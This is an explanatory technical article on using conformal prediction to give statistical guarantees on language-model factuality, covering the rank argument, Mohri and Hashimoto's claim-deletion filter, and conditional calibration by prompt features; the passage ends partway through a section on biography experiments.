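# Statistical guarantees on the factuality of language model output through conformal filtering

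## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and why apply it to language models?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching an error rate to a predictive model's output. The user picks a tolerable rate, e.g. 10%, and the method returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with probability at least 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Researchers have usually applied it to classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and regression models, which predict a number. More recently they have applied it to large language models, which write free text, some of it false.

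Such errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that the evidence does not support. Their frequency depends heavily on the questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code, with two follow-up questions each, and required citations for factual assertions. A second model fetched the cited sources and checked whether they supported the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% on its own and 30.2% with web search, the lowest rate in the test. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode had 53.8% without web search and 38.2% with it. The rates count a true claim with a bad citation as a hallucination, and the coding part counts whole responses, so they are not exactly shares of false statements. *HalluHard* cites a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on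 LongFact, an older test built on well-documented topics.

Later models do better, but it is hard to say by how much. The Next Web (2026) reported a fall from 12.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports substantially fewer factual errors on conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and warns that error rates on such cases are much higher than in ordinary use. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford pointed out in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the card does not always explain its evaluations properly. In any case, a reader can learn little from a benchmark average about whether a particular answer is correct.

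A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it produces, and a user can also ask it how sure it is of an answer, but neither measure of confidence comes with a guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that an image classifier's output probabilities are only estimates and may be badly overfitted to the training data. Nothing in training ensures that answers with a stated probability of 90% are right nine times in ten. For language models, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, cite several studies that found the probabilities too high even on wrong answers, and evidence that alignment training, which adapts a model to human preferences, made this worse. Those studies are now old, and current models may well be better calibrated.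 But even with a much better model, only a comparison with labelled outcomes can show how often answers scored 0.9 are correct. Conformal prediction uses that comparison to produce a provable error rate.

### Split conformal prediction on a classification task

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, so named because it keeps the data used to train the model separate from the data used to set the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates explain it with a classifier that assigns a probability to each of K possible labels for a photograph. The classifier is already trained and stays fixed. The user also has a calibration set of n correctly labeled photographs, say 500, that were not used in training.

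The next ingredient is a score s(x, y) for how badly a label y fits a photograph x. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to that label, so that a label with probability 0.97 has a score of 0.03 and a label with probability 0.02 has a score of 0.98. (High scores are bad here. The confidence scores that other methods give to claims run the other way.) The user computes this score for the correct label of every calibration photograph, sorts the n results from smallest to largest, and takes as the threshold q̂ the one in position

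k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉,

where α is the target error rate, in this setting the highest acceptable probability of missing the correct label, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 500 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is 450.9, so q̂ is the 451st smallest score.

When a new photograph arrives, the user computes the score of every possible label, and the labels with scores of at most q̂ form the prediction set. If q̂ is 0.93, the set contains every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.07. That may be one label for a clear picture of a fox squirrel and several for a blurred one, so the size of the set indicates how hard the case is.

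### The rank argument

The guarantee, called coverage, is that the prediction set contains the new photograph's correct label with probability at least 1−α. The proof makes one assumption about the data, which is that they are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pile, which are not independent. Exchangeability is therefore a somewhat weaker assumption than independent and identically distributed data.

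The calibration scores are S₁, …, Sₙ, and Sₙ₊₁ is the score of the new photograph's correct label, a score nobody can compute yet. The photographs are exchangeable and the same fixed function s produces all n+1 scores, so the scores are exchangeable too. If we assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal, all (n+1)! orderings are equally likely, and the new score has any given rank in exactly n! of them. The probability of each rank is therefore n!/(n+1)!, or 1/(n+1).

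It remains to connect the rank to the threshold. The set contains the correct label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂, and q̂ is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. If Sₙ₊₁ is at or below that value, at most k−1 calibration scores lie beneath it, so its rank among all n+1 scores is k or lower. If its rank is k or lower, at most k−1 calibration scores lie beneath it, so the k-th smallest of them cannot be smaller than Sₙ₊₁. The two events are the same, and so

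P(the set contains the correct label) = P(rank of Sₙ₊₁ ≤ k) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

The last step holds because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. Ties between scores can only raise the probability. Without ties, rounding adds less than 1/(n+1) to the target coverage of 1−α. In the example, coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%.

The proof fails without the n+1 in the formula. Taking the 450th of the 500 scores, the plain 90% point, would give 450/501, or 89.8%, which is short of the promised 90%. The correction matters more when the calibration set is small. If α is less than 1/(n+1), the formula gives position n+1 in a list of only n scores. *Theoretical Foundations* and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) both note that the convention in this case is to set the threshold at infinity and return every label. The method therefore needs at least 9 calibration examples before it can exclude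 any label at a 10% error rate, and at least 99 at a 1% rate.

### What the proof needs and what it does without

The argument does not depend on the quality of the classifier, and it does not require a large sample or knowledge of the distribution of the photographs. Angelopoulos and Bates ask how the sets can be valid if the model behind them is arbitrarily bad. They can be valid because a bad model produces larger sets. If the scores were random noise, the method would return a random selection of labels large enough to include the correct one 90% of the time, which for a task with 1,000 labels means about 900 of them. Those sets would be valid but useless, so nearly all of the method's practical value has to come from the score.

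The guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, which fails if, for instance, users start sending different kinds of prompts after calibration. The second is that the scoring rule is fixed before anyone uses the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a naive procedure that computes scores on the same examples that trained the model. The model will probably fit those examples too well, so their scores will be too low compared with the score of a fresh example, and the threshold will be too low as well. The rank argument fails because the new example is now distinguishable from the old ones. A less obvious violation is to try five scoring rules on the calibration set, keep the one that gives the smallest prediction sets, and then compute the threshold from the same examples, because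 the choice of rule then depends on the calibration data.

The probability 1−α is also an average over the draws of both the calibration set and the new example, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee. The simple score used above tends to give less than the promised coverage on hard subgroups of photographs and more on easy ones, as Angelopoulos and Bates observe, but the overall coverage can still be correct.

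### Sets of answers in free text

Some language tasks resemble the photograph example because they have a fixed set of possible answers. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to questions with four or five options in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, and found that its uncertainty estimates were closely correlated with accuracy. A prediction set such as {C, D} is easy to read and can also be useful. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) removes the options outside the set and gives the model the shortened question.

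Conformal prediction is harder to apply to free text, because the procedure requires a score for every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words. Many different texts may also be acceptable answers to one question, while changing a single word can make an acceptable text false. Even if someone could compute the set, a reader would struggle to use it. A doctor who receives eight versions of a radiology report, with an assurance that at least one is probably right, still has to find out which one, whereas the multiple-choice reader has to decide between only two letters.

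Quach and colleagues addressed the first of these problems, the impossibility of listing all texts, by having the model propose candidates. Their procedure samples responses one at a time and adds each to the set unless its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to a response already there. It stops when a measure of confidence in the whole set is high enough or the sampling budget runs out. The procedure has three thresholds, for similarity, quality and confidence, but the rank argument works for only one. They therefore tried many combinations of thresholds on calibration prompts and counted how often each produced a set with no acceptable response. They kept a combination only if so few failures would be unlikely given a true failure rate above the target, and they corrected for testing many combinations.

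The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the thresholds it selects give a new prompt a set that contains at least one acceptable response with probability at least 1−ε. If no combination of thresholds passes the test, the method returns nothing.

A toy calculation in the paper illustrates how many samples the method needs. If each sampled response were acceptable with a known probability p, independently of the others, reaching an error rate of ε would take log ε / log(1−p) samples, rounded up. For ε = 0.1, that is 7 samples when p is 0.3 and 22 when p is 0.1. The experiments allowed at most 20 samples, and such a cap limits which error rates are achievable. The method therefore helps least where the model is weakest, because acceptable responses are rarer there and more samples are needed.

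The tests covered chest X-ray reports, news summaries and short trivia questions, with models that are small by today's standards (the largest was LLaMA-13B). Averaged over 100 trials, the failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia questions, stopping rules that used the model's probabilities cut the overall measure of set size to less than half that of a baseline that only counted samples. On the longer texts, the baseline produced sets of competitive size, which suggests that the probability of a long response is a weak indicator of whether it is acceptable.

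"Acceptable" also meant something different in each task. A trivia answer had to match a reference answer exactly, and an X-ray report had to agree with the radiologist's report on 14 automatically extracted labels. A news summary needed only enough overlap in wording with a human-written summary. The theorem holds for whichever criterion the user supplies, but a summary containing a false sentence can still pass the overlap test.

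A guarantee about whole responses leaves the reader unsure of the individual sentences, so Quach and colleagues added a second step. It scores each sentence in the sampled responses and keeps those above a threshold, which is calibrated so that, with high probability, every sentence kept is acceptable. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) removes unreliable claims from a single answer instead of using a set of responses.

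## How does deleting claims produce a guarantee?

Stanford computer scientists Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto developed the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. It splits a language model's answer into separate claims and deletes those with the lowest confidence scores. With a probability that the user chooses in advance, say 80% or 90%, the remaining text contains no false claims. Deleting doubtful claims obviously makes an answer more reliable, but that doesn't explain where an exact probability could come from, or how a method that no longer returns a set is related to prediction sets.

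### An answer as a set of statements

The connection is entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", which entails "Lincoln was born in the United States". For any answer y, Mohri and Hashimoto define the set

E(y) = {y′ : y′ ⇒ y},

where the double arrow means "entails". The set contains every statement that entails y, i.e. every more specific way in which y could be true. They write y* for the reference, the body of facts against which a judge checks the answer. The answer is correct if y* entails it, and by definition this is the same as saying that y* belongs to E(y). "The set contains the truth" and "the answer is correct" therefore describe one event, and a method that guarantees the first guarantees the second.

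A vaguer answer has a larger set. Mohri and Hashimoto use the example of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The full answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. Suppose a model answers "Springfield, Illinois". The set for this answer contains every statement that places the birth somewhere in Springfield, so it excludes the farm in Kentucky. Backing off to "Illinois" adds the rest of the state but still excludes the farm. Backing off to "the United States" includes it. An empty answer makes no claim, so every statement entails it and its set always contains the truth. The prediction set for a photograph grew by adding labels, but this set grows as the text becomes less specific, without anyone having to list its members.

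The reference can be very broad, such as the Wikipedia pages on a topic or all facts a Google search can find. The theorem also holds for any definition of entailment, including the verdicts of an expert or an automated fact checker, as long as the empty answer always passes. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates the idea by treating the truth as a set of claims and counting a new claim as factual if those claims together imply it. This is probably closer to how people check an answer, one claim at a time.

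### From calibration answers to a filter

The method needs a way to make an answer gradually vaguer. Mohri and Hashimoto call this a back-off function, which takes the model's answer and a threshold t and returns a version that makes weaker claims as t rises. Their back-off function does this by deleting claims.

First, the language model writes an answer to each calibration prompt. A splitter then breaks the answer into claims, a scoring rule gives each claim a confidence score, and a judge labels each claim true or false. From the scores and labels, the user computes the answer's safe threshold, which is the lowest cut-off at which, and above which, every claim kept is true. In symbols,

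r(x, y*) = inf{t : for every j ≥ t, all claims kept at cut-off j are true},

where x is the prompt and inf, the infimum, means in effect the smallest such value.

If the filter keeps only claims that score strictly above the cut-off, the safe threshold is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. Suppose an answer has five claims that score 0.90, 0.75, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.20, and the third and fifth are false. Its safe threshold is 0.55. Any lower cut-off keeps the false claim at 0.55, while a cut-off of 0.55 or higher removes both false claims but also the true claim at 0.40. An answer with no false claims is safe at every cut-off, so it receives the lowest threshold available.

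Each calibration answer, however long, contributes a single number. The user sorts the n numbers and takes the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold q̂, as with the photographs. When a new prompt arrives, the model answers it, the splitter divides the answer into claims, the scoring rule scores them, and the filter deletes every claim that scores q̂ or less. A language model then merges the remaining claims into readable prose. Only calibration needs the judge. If merging neither adds nor removes claims, the judge has to label each claim only once, rather than label every possible shortened version of the answer.

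### The theorem and its two bounds

The theorem assumes that the calibration prompts, with their references, and the new prompt are exchangeable. It also assumes that the back-off function returns the empty answer at its highest setting, and that α is at least 1/(n+1). Under these conditions,

P(the filtered answer is correct) ≥ 1−α.

The upper bound needs two further conditions. No two safe thresholds may be equal, and the sets E(y) must be nested, meaning that a higher cut-off never removes a statement from the set. Then

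P(the filtered answer is correct) ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

For the lower bound, the rank argument shows that the new answer's safe threshold, which is unknown, is at most q̂ with probability at least 1−α. When q̂ is at least that high, every surviving claim is true by the definition of "safe". This step depends on the words "and above which" in the definition. A back-off function that rewrites the text at each setting might produce a correct version at 0.5 and an incorrect one at 0.7. If the definition allowed 0.5 as that answer's safe threshold, a q̂ of 0.7 would exceed it and the reader would still get an error.

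The upper bound also needs the converse, that an answer filtered below its safe threshold contains an error. This can fail for a back-off function whose sets are not nested, because a version below the safe threshold may happen to be correct. Correct answers would then be more frequent than the bound allows. Deleting claims does produce nested sets if the merging is faithful, because removing a claim cannot make any of the others false.

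The upper bound on how often answers are correct shows that the filter is not much stricter than the user asked for, given the scoring rule. The upper and lower bounds are about four percentage points apart with 25 calibration answers and 0.2 points apart with 500.

Mohri and Hashimoto assume "without loss of generality" that safe thresholds are distinct. The lower bound holds without this assumption, but the upper bound can fail when thresholds tie. All answers without a false claim share the lowest available safe threshold, so ties are common when the model is often right. Suppose that 78% of a model's unfiltered answers are entirely correct and the user sets α at 0.5. Deletion cannot make a correct answer wrong, so at least 78% of the filtered answers are correct, far above the upper bound of 50% plus 1/(n+1). The upper bound is therefore useful only for targets above the model's unfiltered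 rate.

Ties at the threshold cause a smaller problem. The original filter keeps a claim whose score equals the threshold q̂, so a false claim with that score would get through. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this by adding a little random noise to the scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, keep only claims that score strictly above the threshold, so the lower bound holds without the noise.

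### An example with nine calibration answers

Suppose nine calibration answers have safe thresholds of 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, and the user sets the target error rate α at 0.2. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth smallest threshold, 0.80. A new answer has four claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30. The filter keeps the first two, which score above 0.80, and deletes the other two, although either may well be true. The table shows the results for the same answer at other target error rates.

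| Target error rate α | Position in the sorted list | Threshold | Scores of surviving claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.95, 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.95, 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.95 | none |
| 0.05 | 10 | infinite | none |

At α = 0.1 the threshold is 0.95, because one of the nine calibration answers contained a false claim with that score. The filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, and the highest-scoring claim in the new answer scores exactly 0.95, so this one calibration error causes the filter to delete every claim in the answer.

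At α = 0.05 the formula gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10, and the list has no tenth value. The threshold is then infinite and the filter deletes every claim, whatever its score. To avoid this, the position must be at most n. Since n is a whole number, the rounding makes no difference, and the condition is

(n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, or equivalently α ≥ 1/(n+1), or n ≥ 1/α − 1.

An error rate of 20% therefore needs at least 4 calibration answers, and a rate of 5% needs at least 19. Using only the minimum is unwise, because the threshold is then the largest safe threshold in the calibration set, and one badly overconfident claim determines it.

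The theorem counts an empty answer as correct. Without this convention, no filter could guarantee 95% correctness for a model that has no information about the subject. But Chen and colleagues point out that the convention can inflate a measured factuality rate when the filter deletes many claims.

The procedure uses only the order of the scores, so a threshold of 0.80 does not mean that each surviving claim is at least 80% likely to be true. If someone squared every score in the example, the threshold would become 0.64 and the same two claims would survive. The scores can be on any scale, as long as it is the same for all answers.

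### The original scoring rules

The guarantee holds for any scoring rule fixed in advance, but the rule decides which claims the filter sacrifices. Mohri and Hashimoto compared five.

The usable scoring method that takes the least computation is to have GPT-4 rate its confidence in each claim as part of the same prompt that splits the answer. The instructions reserve a score of 1 for obvious facts, such as that the earth is round, and a score of 0 for claims that are very obscure or hard for anyone to know, such as the birthdays of little-known people. The score therefore partly measures how well known a fact is, as a stand-in for whether GPT-4 is likely to have it right.

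Frequency scoring has GPT-4 answer the same prompt five more times at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes the answers vary, and then judge whether each new answer supports the claim. The score is essentially the number of new answers that do. The idea is that a birthplace the model has learned will tend to recur, while an invented one will change from one answer to the next. A mistake that the model makes consistently will still score well. Because the frequency score has only a few possible values, ties are frequent, and the confidence score breaks them.

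The remaining three rules are for comparison. Random scoring draws each score from a normal distribution and ignores the claim. Ordinal scoring numbers the claims backward from the end of the answer, starting at 0, so a threshold of 3 removes the last four claims of every answer regardless of their content. Oracle scoring gives true claims 1 and false claims 0, which requires already knowing the labels. Because it removes only false claims, it shows the best result that any scoring rule could achieve.

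Mohri and Hashimoto also tried replacing each score with the claim's rank within its answer, divided by the number of claims in that answer. The filter then removes roughly the same percentage of every answer. On average it removed somewhat more than with the plain scores, but the amount varied less between answers.

### The GPT-4 experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto ran the experiments in the winter of 2023–24, using GPT-4 for all the writing, splitting, scoring and merging. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They took the first 50 prompts from each of three datasets. The FActScore prompts are requests for biographies of people, the Natural Questions prompts are real Google queries, and the MATH prompts are mathematics problems, for which each step of the solution counts as a claim. They labeled the claims by hand before running any experiment.

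To check the guarantee, they randomly divided each set of 50 prompts into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, computed the threshold on the calibration half, and measured how many filtered answers in the test half contained no false claim. They repeated this 1,000 times. With frequency scoring, the average share of such answers closely followed the target on all three datasets, for targets from GPT-4's unfiltered rate upward. Random division makes the two halves exchangeable, so the theorem more or less dictates this result. The test shows that the procedure works as described, but not that real users' prompts will resemble the calibration prompts.

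Individual splits varied more, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Mohri and Hashimoto attribute the variation to the small calibration sets and expect it to vanish with larger ones. But some of it must come from the test sets, because even if a threshold had a true success rate of exactly 80%, the rate measured on 25 answers would have a standard deviation of 0.08.

The second test measured how many claims had to be removed to make answers correct more often. This time they left out one prompt at a time, calibrated on the rest, and plotted the share of correct answers against the share of claims removed. For the biographies, which had the most room to improve, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, while about half of the claims remained. (The results section gives the starting share as about 25%, but the introduction gives 30%, a difference of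 two or three answers out of 50.) On Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points from a starting value between 75% and 78%. On MATH, a similar gain required removing only about 10% of the claims, and the introduction reports that the share could go from 75% to 95%.

According to its abstract, *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* achieves guarantees of 80 to 90% "while retaining the majority" of the original output. That description is fair for two of the datasets but generous for the biographies, where only a slim majority of the output remains even at the 80% guarantee.

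With α at 0.2, the filter removed about half of the claims from most biographies, rather than simply keeping the easy ones and discarding the hard ones. It cut the date and place of birth and the award nominations from GPT-4's text on the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept his career at The Globe and Mail, his books and his teaching. A few biographies lost more. The filter reduced a paragraph about the architect Zelma Wilson to the statement that she was an American architect. It removed every claim about the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, so the merging step produced an admission of uncertainty and the advice to use a search engine.

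One of the MATH problems asked for the value of i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 took the middle term to be i instead of −i and so got 3i. The filter deleted the wrong step and the conclusion, leaving a correct partial solution, i + i⁻²⁵ + i, for the reader to finish.

### Allowing some false claims

The guarantee treats an answer with one false claim in twenty the same as an answer that is false throughout. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore also offer a weaker version, often called partial factuality. The user chooses a fraction a, say 0.8, and an answer passes if at least that fraction of its surviving claims are true. The safe threshold becomes the lowest cut-off at which, and above which, the answer passes. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and the result is

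P(at least a fraction a of the surviving claims are true) ≥ 1−α.

Setting a to 1 gives the original guarantee. For smaller values the upper bound no longer holds, because a higher cut-off can make an answer worse by deleting true claims and leaving a false one. For example, suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the second is false. If a is 0.75, the complete answer passes because 80% of its claims are true. If the filter removes the two lowest-scoring claims, only two of the remaining three are true and the answer fails. The answer passes again once the cut-off reaches 0.8, which removes the false claim, and it passes at every higher cut-off. Its safe threshold is therefore 0.8, the same as under the strict rule, even though the complete answer passed.

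This may be one reason the relaxation helped so little. Mohri and Hashimoto tried a = 0.7 on the biographies, 0.9 on Natural Questions and 0.8 on MATH. The filter removed fewer claims than before, but they describe the gains as small.

A limit on the number of false claims avoids the difficulty, since deleting a claim can never increase that number. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, calibrated a biography filter to allow up to three false claims. They chose this limit because their scores were only loosely related to the truth on that task, and a filter that tolerated no errors would have deleted too much. In the example with five claims, a limit of one false claim would let the whole answer through. The drawback is that a fixed limit doesn't depend on length, so a filtered biography with four claims, three of them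 false, would satisfy a limit of three.

The strict version is still used. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the filter to questions whose answers draw on several retrieved documents. It fixes a at 1 and aims for error rates of 10% and 5%.

### Replacing claims with vaguer ones

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) object in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that deletion is a crude way to make an answer vaguer. It works for a biography with twenty claims, but the answer to "Where was Lincoln born?" has only one, and deleting it leaves nothing. The entailment picture suggests replacing "Springfield" with "the United States" instead of deleting it. The theorem would permit this because it requires only a back-off function that ends in the empty answer.

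Jiang and colleagues sample many answers to a question and group those that mean the same. They start with the most frequent answer and add others in order of similarity to it. For the date of Brexit, if the most frequent answer is 2020, they would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. At each stage a language model writes a claim just vague enough to cover the answers collected so far. Nothing ensures that each claim entails the next, so the sets may not be nested. Mohri and Hashimoto handle that case by requiring safety at every higher setting. Jiang and colleagues instead choose a setting by the same kind of statistical testing as Quach and colleagues. Angelopoulos and Bates call this approach Learn then Test, and it works even when the error rate does not fall steadily from one setting to the next.

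For longer texts, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, have the model write a series of increasingly vague versions of each doubtful claim, ending with nothing, and keep the most specific version whose confidence exceeds the threshold. A full date of birth might become just the year. They compared this with deletion on five models and two sets of factual questions, plotting the share of unsupported claims against the amount of information kept. Rewriting reduced the area under that curve by up to 35.61% (lower is better). The comparison measures the average share of unsupported claims, so it does not show how often a rewritten answer would contain none, which is what Mohri and Hashimoto guarantee. Calibrating that stricter guarantee would also take more labeling, because a judge would have to check the vaguer versions of a claim as well as the original.

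## What does "90% factual" promise for one question on one topic?

Setting the target error rate α to 0.1 guarantees a 90% chance that an answer contains no false claims, averaged over random calibration sets and random questions from the same source as the calibration prompts. For one particular filter and one kind of question, the chance may be well below 90%. The guarantee also covers the answer as a whole and gives no probability for any single claim in it.

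### The luck of the calibration set

An operator often calibrates once and keeps the same threshold for a long time. Because the guarantee is marginal, that particular threshold may do worse than 90%. If the prompts are independent, a short calculation shows how much worse.

Let F(t) be the probability that a new answer's safe threshold is at most t, and assume for simplicity that safe thresholds never tie. With the threshold at q̂, the filter's true coverage, meaning the long-run share of answers that it leaves without a false claim, is F(q̂). Applying F to the n calibration thresholds turns them into n independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. Since q̂ is the k-th smallest safe threshold, F(q̂) is the k-th smallest of those uniform numbers, which has a Beta distribution:

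true coverage ~ Beta(k, n+1−k), where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

The mean is k/(n+1), the same figure as in the rank argument. The standard deviation is

√( k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)) ).

At α = 0.1, this is about 4 percentage points for 50 calibration answers and about 1 point for 1,000. With 50 answers, 43% of calibration sets produce a filter whose true coverage is below 90%, and 11% produce one below 85%. With 1,000 answers, nearly half of the sets still produce a filter with coverage below 90%, but rarely below 88%.

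An operator who wants assurance about one specific filter can choose a later threshold from the sorted list. With 50 answers, using the 49th smallest safe threshold instead of the 46th gives about 97% confidence that true coverage is at least 90%. The filter then deletes as much text as it would at α = 0.04.

### Easy and hard prompts

The guarantee averages over prompts as well. Suppose that 80% of prompts are easy and 20% are hard, and that filtered answers contain a false claim 5% of the time on easy prompts and 30% of the time on hard ones. The overall error rate is

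0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10,

which is exactly the target. Someone who asks only hard questions nevertheless gets a flawed answer almost one time in three. A larger calibration set does not help, because it only brings the average closer to 10%.

The imbalance arises because the same threshold applies to both groups. Fabricated claims about a subject the model has learned little about may still get high scores, and a threshold high enough to remove them would also remove a lot of accurate text about better-known subjects.

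### Whole answers and single claims

An answer with one false claim counts as flawed just as an answer with twenty does, so the share of claims that are false can be far from 10%. Suppose 100 filtered answers have ten claims each and ten of the answers are flawed. If each flawed answer has one false claim, 1% of all claims are false. If every claim in the flawed answers is false, 10% are. The share can be much higher if the flawed answers are longer. If the 90 other answers keep only two claims each and the ten flawed ones keep twenty, all false, then 200 of the 380 remaining claims are false, and the filter still meets its target.

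Empty answers count as correct, so the error rate can be higher among answers that still contain text. If the filter empties 50 of 100 answers and ten of the other 50 contain a false claim, the error rate is 10% over all answers but 20% over the non-empty ones.

### Why no method can cover every prompt

The obvious remedy for the uneven error rates would be a guarantee for each prompt separately:

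P(the filtered answer is correct | the prompt is x) ≥ 1−α for every x.

Cherian and colleagues cite proofs by Vladimir Vovk and by Rina Foygel Barber and co-authors that this is impossible without strong assumptions about the data, except with vacuous output. The difficulty is that most prompts are practically unique. A calibration set of a few thousand answers is unlikely to contain a second request for the biography of one particular architect, so the data cannot rule out that everything the model writes about her is false. A method that must work for every possible distribution has to allow for this at each prompt, and the only safe output in that case is the empty answer. It would therefore have to delete everything at least 90% of the time. (A question that thousands of customers ask in the same words is an exception, since the operator can calibrate on the repetitions.)

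A guarantee for groups of prompts is achievable. A group-conditional guarantee has the form

P(the filtered answer is correct | the prompt belongs to G) ≥ 1−α

for every group G on a list that someone draws up in advance. If the groups do not overlap, the simplest method is to compute a separate threshold for each, and the rank argument then applies within each group. In the example above, hard prompts would get a higher threshold and easy prompts a lower one, until both had an error rate of about 10%. People with easy questions would see more errors than before, although they would also get more text.

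The main drawback of separate thresholds is the labeling they require. The minimum of 9 calibration answers at a 10% error rate applies to every group, and the Beta spread depends on the size of the group. If an operator divides 1,000 labeled answers evenly among 20 topics, each topic has 50, and the standard deviation of its coverage is 4 points, compared with 1 point for the undivided set. Separate thresholds are also awkward when groups overlap. A question about an obscure nineteenth-century chemist might belong to science, history and little-known people, which gives it three thresholds. Using the highest would be safe but would delete more than necessary.

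### Conditional calibration

Cherian and colleagues make the threshold a function of the prompt, which lets them handle overlapping groups and continuous quantities such as prompt length. They adapt a method that Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed for conformal prediction in general.

The user first chooses features of the prompt and the answer, written Φ(X). The candidate threshold functions are all weighted sums of these features, g(X) = Φ(X)ᵀβ, where β is the list of weights. For example, if the features are a constant and the prompt's length, g is a linear function of that length.

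The next ingredient is quantile regression. Ordinary regression fits an average, whereas quantile regression fits a value that a chosen fraction of the data lie below. It does this by penalizing misses unequally. If r is an answer's safe threshold minus the fitted value, the penalty (known as the pinball loss) is

ℓ(r) = (1−α)·r when r ≥ 0, and α·|r| when r < 0.

At α = 0.1, the penalty for a fitted value that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. The best fit therefore lies above roughly 90% of the safe thresholds.

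Fitting the function to the calibration answers alone would not give an exact guarantee. The fit would depend on their safe thresholds but not on the new answer's, so the new answer would no longer be interchangeable with the others. The method therefore adds the new answer to the regression with a guessed, or imputed, safe threshold S, and obtains a fitted function g_S. A guess passes if S ≤ g_S(Xₙ₊₁), and the largest guess that passes becomes the cut-off for the new answer:

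q̂(Xₙ₊₁) = sup{S : S ≤ g_S(Xₙ₊₁)}.

The earlier example, with nine calibration answers and α = 0.2, shows how this works when the only feature is a constant. The three largest safe thresholds in that example were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. Adding a guess makes ten numbers, and the fitted constant is the eighth smallest. A guess of 0.75 is the eighth smallest, so it passes, and so does a guess of 0.80. A guess of 0.85 fails because the eighth smallest number is then 0.80, which is below the guess. The cut-off is therefore 0.80, the same as under the original method.

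One of the possible guesses is the new answer's true safe threshold, although nobody knows which. For that guess, the regression treats all n+1 answers alike. Since the fit minimizes the total penalty, no small change in β can reduce it, and this condition forces a balance. For every function f in the chosen class, the sum over all n+1 answers of

f(X) · (1{safe threshold ≤ g(X)} − (1−α))

is zero, apart from a small correction for answers that the fitted function passes through exactly. (The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise.) By exchangeability, each answer makes the same expected contribution to the sum, so the new answer's expected contribution must be zero too:

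E[ f(Xₙ₊₁) · (1{the filtered answer is correct} − (1−α)) ] = 0.

Cherian and colleagues remove the correction by adding a little randomness to the cut-off. This makes coverage exactly 1−α instead of at least 1−α, but two runs on the same answer may delete different claims.

Group guarantees are a special case. Suppose one feature equals 1 for prompts in group G and 0 for all others. Taking f to be that feature removes every prompt outside G from the equation, which then reduces to

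P(the filtered answer is correct | the prompt belongs to G) = 1−α.

Groups may overlap, because each has its own feature, and a prompt's threshold is the sum of the weights of all the groups it belongs to. A constant feature recovers the marginal guarantee. This result also averages over calibration sets, so the factuality rate with any one set can still differ from the target by chance.

### Biographies by page views

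To test the method, Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for short biographies of 8,516 people sampled from Wikipedia. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims, and a language model labeled each claim by comparing it with relevant Wikipedia passages. The filter allowed up to three false claims. The features were a constant, the number of times the person's Wikipedia page was viewed in January 2023, and the square and cube of that number, so the threshold could vary smoothly with fame.

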